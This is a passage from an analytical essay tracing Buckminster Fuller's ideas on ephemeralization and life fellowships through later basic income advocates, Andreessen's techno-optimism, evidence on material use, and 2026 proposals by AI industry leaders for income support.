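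In a 2025 reply, Santens contrasted "some pandemic-era null results" from recent cash trials with what he considers a very large number of positive ones. The timing matters because the pandemic and the government's emergency payments disrupted everyone's work and income, including the comparison group's. His 2017 speech listed results from the United States, Canada, India, Namibia and Lebanon, including better school attendance, more new businesses and, in some places, longer working hours. He thought new businesses appeared partly because their customers also had more money, an effect that a trial paying scattered individuals cannot capture. But several of these results come from much poorer places, some appeared in only one study, and better attendance among schoolchildren differs from the return to study that Fuller had in mind for adults.

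A similar hope appears in *Getting Paid in Our Jobless Future*, which describes the entrepreneur Marshall Brain's plan to pay every American adult $25,000 a year. Brain expects people to spend many years in school learning to do something robots can't, and he points out that J. K. Rowling wrote the first Harry Potter book while living on state benefits. Rowling is a good example of Fuller's one in ten thousand, but her benefits were means-tested, which weakens her case as evidence that the payment has to go to everybody.

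### Advocates who name Fuller

The American novelist Robert Anton Wilson drew on Fuller's ideas as well as his quotation in *The RICH Economy*, an essay from *The Illuminati Papers* (1980). Wilson argues that unemployment is the healthy condition of an advanced society. He credits Fuller with the idea of ephemeralization, refers readers to *Operating Manual for Spaceship Earth* for more evidence, and at the end repeats Fuller's question about what people were interested in before they had to earn a living. In *Doomsday May Be Cancelled* (1981), he wrote that humanity's survival might depend on how many people read and understood Fuller's *Critical Path*.

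RICH stands for "Rising Income through Cybernetic Homeostasis", and Wilson devised the plan with the inventor L. Wayne Benner. The government would offer $100,000 to any worker who designs a machine to replace himself and everyone else doing the same work. It would then guarantee a minimum income, raise it by perhaps 5 per cent a year for ten years, and eventually turn it into a "national dividend", every citizen's share of the gross national product. Massive spending on adult education would prevent boredom. The $100,000 reward is the cleverest part because it gives workers a reason to welcome automation, which Fuller thought they resisted out of fear.

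Wilson traces the dividend to the British engineer C. H. Douglas and says Fuller revived it, but gives no reference for Fuller's version. The life fellowships in the *Operating Manual* were not a share of national output. Wilson also claims the dividend would not cause inflation as long as the payments equalled the gross national product, but people already receive that product as wages, profits and rents. If the government issued the same amount again in new money, people would have twice as much income to spend on the same goods. If it raised the money by taxation, it would have to take all of their existing income.

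Later campaigners came across Fuller's name through Wilson's essay. *Die RICH-Ökonomie*, by Dilthey and Drescher, presented the essay's plan to German readers, and it circulated on a German basic income mailing list in January 2007. During the pandemic, *The End of Work (As We Know It) Part 2*, an essay from the anarchist think tank Center for a Stateless Society, discussed the plan alongside the basic income that Andrew Yang had promised as a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination.

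Santens is closer to practical politics. According to his own website, Yang has acknowledged him as an influence. In the 2017 speech, Santens credits Fuller with the idea of ephemeralization but corrects him slightly, describing "everything with nothing" as a limit that technology can approach but never reach.

Santens, however, bases the right to a payment on Thomas Paine's argument in the 1790s that landowners owe everyone else a rent for the earth. He adds that taxpayers funded the basic research behind modern technology, and that everyone alive has inherited the knowledge of earlier generations. He has since published several ways to raise the money. By his estimates, a 10 per cent value-added tax would pay every American more than $450 a month, and a tax that large companies pay in their own newly issued shares would provide about $365. Together they would provide roughly $815 a month,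 which is short of $1,000, but the proposals identify who would pay.

Wenger's speech, by contrast, makes much of this case without citing Fuller. Wenger hopes that paid work will shrink as farming did, from the main activity of life to something barely noticeable, and that people will spend the time learning, creating and sharing knowledge. His hopes closely resemble Fuller's, but he cites Paine, Milton Friedman and Martin Luther King Jr. instead.

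### Older and stronger roots

The idea of paying everyone is much older than Fuller's version. Karl Widerquist, in *The Deep and Enduring History of Universal Basic Income*, credits the English radical Thomas Spence with the first full proposal, in the 1790s. Spence's plan remained so obscure that others reinvented it independently many times, so we can infer very little about who had read whom from a shared belief in an income for all.

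John Maynard Keynes made the economic argument about automation in a 1930 essay, describing technological unemployment as a "temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought humanity's lasting problem would be how to use its leisure. He did not propose a basic income in that essay, but he raised a complication that Fuller's paragraph leaves out: machines can satisfy absolute needs such as food, but no amount of production can satisfy everyone who wants to be ahead of the neighbours. O'Reilly built his 2016 discussion of basic income around this essay and the ideas of Paine and Buchheit, and did not mention Fuller.

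The economist Robert Theobald made a more definite proposal than Fuller. He wanted the government to set a minimum income above the poverty line and make up the difference for anyone whose income fell below it. In 1964, six years before Fuller's paragraph appeared in *New York* magazine, Theobald and others sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It warned that automated production was breaking the link between jobs and income, and it called for an adequate income as a matter of right.

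Friedman's negative income tax had even more political influence. It would pay people a fraction of the amount by which their income falls short of a threshold. With a threshold of $10,000 and a rate of one half, someone with no earnings would receive $5,000. Someone earning $4,000 would receive $3,000 and have $7,000 in all, so work would always leave a person better off. Wilson describes the scheme as topping everyone up to the threshold, which misses this point, because under a full top-up a low-paid worker gains nothing by working. Friedman and other economists wanted a simpler and more effective way to relieve poverty, and Friedman's reasons had little to do with machines. In 1971 the House of Representatives passed a weaker version, which fell ten votes short in the Senate.

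Widerquist includes Fuller in one of three groups that separately began promoting a guaranteed income in the early to mid-1960s: welfare rights activists and feminists, economists such as Friedman, and futurists "such as Robert Theobald and Buckminster Fuller", who wanted to protect workers from the computer revolution. The mention is brief and a little generous to Fuller, whose fellowships were not quite a guaranteed income. The futurists' argument faded in the 1980s and 1990s. Widerquist attributes the revival after 2010 to many causes, including the financial crisis, new cash trials, campaigns in Europe and new worries about automation. Bloggers and magazines were circulating Fuller's paragraph during those same years, which suggests that its popularity was more a result of the revival than a cause of it.

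## Fuller in arguments about AI, abundance and optional work

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, quotes Fuller in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) to support an economy in which people go on working for wages indefinitely. He writes that technology leads to what Fuller called ephemeralization, and therefore to "material abundance for everyone". He also lists Fuller among more than fifty "patron saints" of his outlook, along with Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly and Douglas Engelbart. These other names suggest that Andreessen may have come to Fuller through Brand's circle. But he never mentions Fuller's view that nobody should have to earn a living, and he thinks a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

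He gives no reference for the sentence he attributes to Fuller, which begins "Technology lets you do more and more with less and less". The idea and most of the wording come from *Nine Chains to the Moon*, but Lloyd Alter's quotation from the book in *Ephemerality* starts at "more and more", so the opening words may be a later paraphrase. According to the Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Quotes*, Fuller said the same thing in so many ways that researchers often cannot find the source of a "rogue" quotation.

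Andreessen makes a more important change when he equates ephemeralization with what economists call dematerialization, which normally means using less material. This leaves out the labour that ephemeralization also saves, so a reader can welcome ephemeralization without asking what happens to wages.

### Cheaper goods instead of an income

Andreessen expects falling prices to spread the gains from technology. As technology lets firms make more from fewer inputs, prices drop, and he counts every drop as a pay rise for whoever buys the product. If AI and energy both become "too cheap to meter", he expects all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. He argues that people will spend what they save on new things, and that there will always be jobs supplying them because human wants are endless. He says he is not a utopian, but Fortune (2023) found that hard to reconcile with the rest of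 the manifesto.

He also argues that inventors keep very little of the value they create, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that they capture about 2 per cent and everybody else gets the rest. Nordhaus studied American business between 1948 and 2001, when most households lived on wages. He counted only the extra profit that comes from innovation, not the ordinary return that owners earn on machines and buildings. If robots did nearly all the work, that ordinary return could make up most of national income while inventors still kept only 2 per cent.

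Lower prices also do little for someone with no income. If a household spends $40,000 a year and the price of everything it buys halves, it can live just as well on $20,000. But if a machine has replaced its only earner, the household still needs another source for that $20,000.

Andreessen would reply that the household can find other work. He appeals to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. For example, an AI system might need one minute to draft a contract and one minute to check an invoice, while a clerk needs an hour for the contract and ten minutes for the invoice. The system is faster at both, but it could draft a contract in the minute it spends on each invoice, so it makes sense to leave the invoices to the clerk.

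This works as long as the system's time is scarce. If the owner can run a second copy that checks invoices for a cent each, nobody will pay the clerk more than that, so a clerk who checks six invoices an hour will earn at most six cents an hour. Comparative advantage still gives the clerk work, but the wages are too low to live on. The lawyer Ellen Brown (2026), in *The Abundance Paradigm*, quotes a ThinkChina article that reaches the same conclusion, that the only jobs likely to last are those "with wages lower than the cost of automation".

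Three centuries of rising wages support Andreessen's case, and he points out that in 2019 the world had more jobs at higher pay than ever before. That record deserves weight, but throughout it there were plenty of tasks that no machine could do. He describes entrepreneurs meeting new wants with "unlimited numbers of people and machines", and whether wages fall depends on how many of those people entrepreneurs still need.

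Andreessen's comparison with zoo animals is weaker. A zoo animal cannot leave, whereas someone with a basic income can take any job on offer. The comparison reflects his belief that people need to be useful. Fuller shared that belief, which is why his life fellows were to have research or thinking to do, but he didn't regard a wage as good evidence that someone was being useful. The two also disagree about planning. Andreessen follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in holding that no central planner can know enough to run an economy, while Fuller wanted computers to tally everyone's wishes for a single world management.

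### Whether technology uses less

Alter's example of ephemeralization is the smartphone. A Radio Shack advertisement from 1991 offered about $3,000 worth of electronic equipment, and a phone weighing less than seven ounces now replaces almost all of it. Ephemeralization is harder to judge across a whole economy. In *More from Less* (2019), the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee argued that the United States had begun to use less material while its economy kept growing. He found that US use of all but six of the 72 resources that the US Geological Survey tracks had peaked.

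Those figures leave out much of the material in goods that Americans import. In 2015 Thomas Wiedmann and colleagues traced materials through trade to the countries that consumed the products, and much of the apparent saving in rich countries disappeared. On average, a 10 per cent rise in national output went with a 6 per cent rise in material use, so countries used more material overall even though they produced more from each tonne. According to the UN Environment Programme, world extraction rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to more than 100 billion by 2024. Per person, that is an increase of over half.

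Cheaper goods help explain how both can be true. Total use is the material in each unit multiplied by the number of units sold. If a manufacturer halves the aluminium in a can and sells 50 per cent more cans, total use falls by 25 per cent, but if the lower price triples sales, total use rises by 50 per cent. When the whole saving goes into the price, total use falls only if each 1 per cent cut in price raises sales by less than 1 per cent, and growth in population or income can cancel even that saving.

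Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas built this rebound into a model in 2017 and applied it to 57 materials and technologies. Technical improvement did not bring about an absolute fall in the use of any of them. They did find falls in a wider set of materials, but most were in toxic substances such as asbestos, which governments had restricted. McAfee also credits governments and public pressure with part of the American decline, so he doesn't claim that technology alone can reduce the use of materials.

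The evidence therefore supports ephemeralization for single products but contradicts it for the world's total consumption. That is compatible with Fuller's promise of plenty, which requires only that supplies stretch far enough to give everyone a decent life, but not with "everything with nothing".

Andreessen wants to raise everyone's energy use to the level of the rich countries and then multiply it by a thousand. Americans use roughly 9 kilowatts each. At a thousand times that rate, eight billion people would use more than 70,000 terawatts, over half as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun. Nearly all of it would end up as heat, whatever its source, and would warm the planet dozens of times as strongly as greenhouse gases do now. Most of this expansion would therefore have to happen away from Earth.

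Resilience's *The flight to the ephemeral* criticizes the writer Kevin Carson for applying Fuller's idea to failing infrastructure without making clear whether cheaper systems are already replacing it or will inevitably do so later. Predictions about AI can also fail to distinguish what is happening from what is expected. Brown thinks AI may reduce the world's total use of resources by making farms, mines and electricity grids more efficient, but her examples are savings per unit, which the rebound effect could cancel. Alter cites a forecast by the consultancy BloombergNEF that demand for copper, which almost everything electrical needs, could exceed supply by more than six million tons a year by the early 2030s.

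Brown also repeats Elon Musk's 2017 estimate that a square of solar panels 100 miles on each side could power the United States. The estimate is about right for the electricity the country used at the time, but electricity met only about a fifth of its final energy needs. Fuller's hopes for solar power depended on the same kind of calculation.

### What the heads of AI companies proposed in 2026

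By 2026 several people building AI were talking about paying those who lost their jobs to it. Knight (2026) collected their positions in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity. Musk, who made the largest promise, expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15, with a "universal high income" for everyone and no need to save.

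The remarks Knight quotes include no plan for funding this. Brown assumes that a high income means something like $50,000 a year. Paying that to about 265 million American adults would cost some $13 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of the country's current output. She doubts that taxes or borrowing could cover it and proposes that the government create the money, as Abraham Lincoln's government did with "greenbacks" during the Civil War. She expects no inflation because automated factories would produce more goods than people could afford to buy.

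That might hold for televisions, but not for rents. Brown also assumes that the income workers lose vanishes from the economy, when much of it would go to the owners of the machines. If the owners spent it, demand would not fall short, so the new money would have no gap to fill.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is more cautious. He wrote that if AI displaces workers on a large scale and permanently lowers the demand for labour, "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support. He suggested that taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for this support, for example through a basic income. His concern for displaced workers is closer to Fuller's original life fellowship, which was for people without jobs, than to Musk's income for all. He also says where the money would come from, which Fuller never did in any usable form.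 But a capital gains tax normally raises money only when owners sell, and owners who expect AI companies to keep growing have good reason to hold their shares.

Amodei's conditions had not been met by the end of 2026, although AI agents were improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its own Claude Fable 5.2. US unemployment that month was only 4.0 per cent, HRD America reported in December. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with mass displacement already under way, although it misses people who have stopped looking for work or whose pay has dropped. Firms may also take years to reorganize around a tool that does two projects in five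 well.

Sam Altman of OpenAI helped fund the American trial of $1,000 monthly payments. In May 2026 he told The Atlantic that he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough. He now prefers giving people a stake in what AI produces, through either public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing capacity.

The form of the stake matters. If computing keeps getting cheaper, as Fuller would have expected, a fixed amount of it will sell for less every year, and people would have to sell it to live on it. A share in a fund would gain value as profits rose, but the fund would have to be enormous. At a 4 per cent return, paying each American adult $12,000 a year would take $300,000 per person, or about $80 trillion in total, roughly two and a half times annual US output. Somebody would first have to buy, tax or donate those shares.

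Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary whom Knight quotes, lists similar options, including a national fund that would own half of all AI shares. He thinks the real difficulty is finding the political will, and hopes some of it will come from AI executives who realize that they need customers with money. Fuller made the same point about mass production and wages. The argument holds for the industry as a whole but gives each company little reason to act, because a firm that paid an extra billion dollars in tax would get back only a small fraction of it in sales.

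None of the statements that Knight quotes from Musk, Amodei or Altman mentions Fuller, so the case that he influenced them rests on resemblance. Musk and Amodei have a better-documented source for their picture of abundance in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines supply a society with everything. Amodei drew on the novels in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, and Musk named SpaceX's floating landing platforms after spaceships in them.

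### The same case without Fuller

In July 2026 Brown defended the universal high income against the charge that it would make people idle. Several of her points could have come from Fuller. She thinks paid work has become a way of keeping people busy, that schools train obedient workers, and that curiosity will keep people learning when nobody forces them to. She cites John Maynard Keynes, who predicted a fifteen-hour work week, and David Graeber on pointless jobs. She doesn't name Fuller, which shows how easily someone can now reach his conclusions through other writers.

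Brown draws her most interesting evidence from history, arguing that a leisure class produced much of the Enlightenment. Robert Boyle, a founder of modern chemistry, was the son of the richest man in the British Isles, and Antoine Lavoisier paid for his laboratory with the profits of collecting taxes for the French crown. Both men had something like a life fellowship and used it well. But she counts the rich men who did science and leaves out the far larger number who did none, so her examples cannot show how many breakthroughs a society would get by freeing everyone from having to work.

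She also cites a survey of 75 adults who grew up without formal schooling, 83 per cent of whom went on to some form of higher education. People whose unschooling went badly may have been less likely to answer. She reports that trials of cash payments have raised employment and graduation rates, but the American trial of $1,000 a month does not support so positive a summary. She concedes that most American trials paid only $500 or $600 a month, and that nobody has tested $50,000 a year.

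Brown takes seriously a fear similar to the one behind Andreessen's zoo, that a government could use digital payments to reward obedience. She proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let people show that they are real and claiming only once without revealing who they are. This would make it hard for an official to cut off a particular dissenter. But a legislature could still reduce everybody's payment, and Brown accepts that somebody could program the payment software to check a person's politics.

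### Who would own the machines

Among recent writers on AI and work, Daniel Pinchbeck (2025), in *Revolution2.0*, is unusual in drawing on Fuller's views about work as well as technology. He calls Fuller perhaps the greatest systems thinker of the twentieth century and says he loves the idea of a "research grant for life", his version of Fuller's life fellowship. The passage comes from his 2016 book *How Soon Is Now*, so he admired the proposal well before the current excitement about AI. Only the new introduction predicts that AI will soon put millions of people out of work. By contrast, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis's talk of technology "dematerializing" and "demonetizing" products resembles Fuller's idea of ephemeralization, but the similar vocabulary alone doesn't show that Fuller influenced him.

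Pinchbeck also describes what he calls Fuller's one error, which was to think that a revolution in design could succeed without a great change in politics. Fuller forgot, Pinchbeck writes, that "social systems are also artifacts of human design". The criticism is fair, and it applies Fuller's own method to politics. If an engineer should redesign a house that wastes material, somebody should also redesign rules of ownership that leave people poor among productive machines. Pinchbeck hopes that displaced office workers will join farmers and the working class in a new revolutionary movement, but people who have just lost good salaries may be more interested in regaining them.

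Other writers on post-scarcity began with ownership. Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist, argued in *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971) that technology could already free people from toil, and that hierarchy and private property kept scarcity going. He wanted small communities to control their own resources through face-to-face assemblies. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), the British writer Aaron Bastani expected automation, solar power and asteroid mining to create extreme abundance. He drew on Karl Marx and Keynes, and preferred free public services such as housing, transport and health care to a basic income.

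Under Bastani's proposal for free housing, tenants would not need a wage to pay rent, a cost that the falling prices Andreessen predicts would leave largely unchanged. But public bodies would have to decide who gets the most desirable homes, such as flats with a sea view. Bookchin's assemblies could decide that locally, but a neighbourhood could not easily own a chip factory that supplies half the world. Fuller offered no answer to either problem because he expected abundance to make ownership unimportant.

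Albert Wenger, the technology investor who costed a basic income in 2019, complains on his blog, Continuations, that people who promise abundance from AI treat AI as a god who will arrive and solve the world's problems. He says they ignore who will hold power, including any power the machines hold. He separates sufficiency, the ability to meet everyone's needs, from abundance, which also covers wants and may have no limit. In those terms, Fuller mostly claimed sufficiency, which is much easier to believe in than the abundance Andreessen promises.

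Wenger believes that growth will increasingly go to the owners of capital, who are already few. He wants a basic income to spread the gains, and he wants each person to have a right to an AI agent that acts for its user rather than for a company or a government. Such an agent would help people bargain, compare prices and deal with officials, but it would have to supplement the basic income rather than replace it, because people would still need money for rent.
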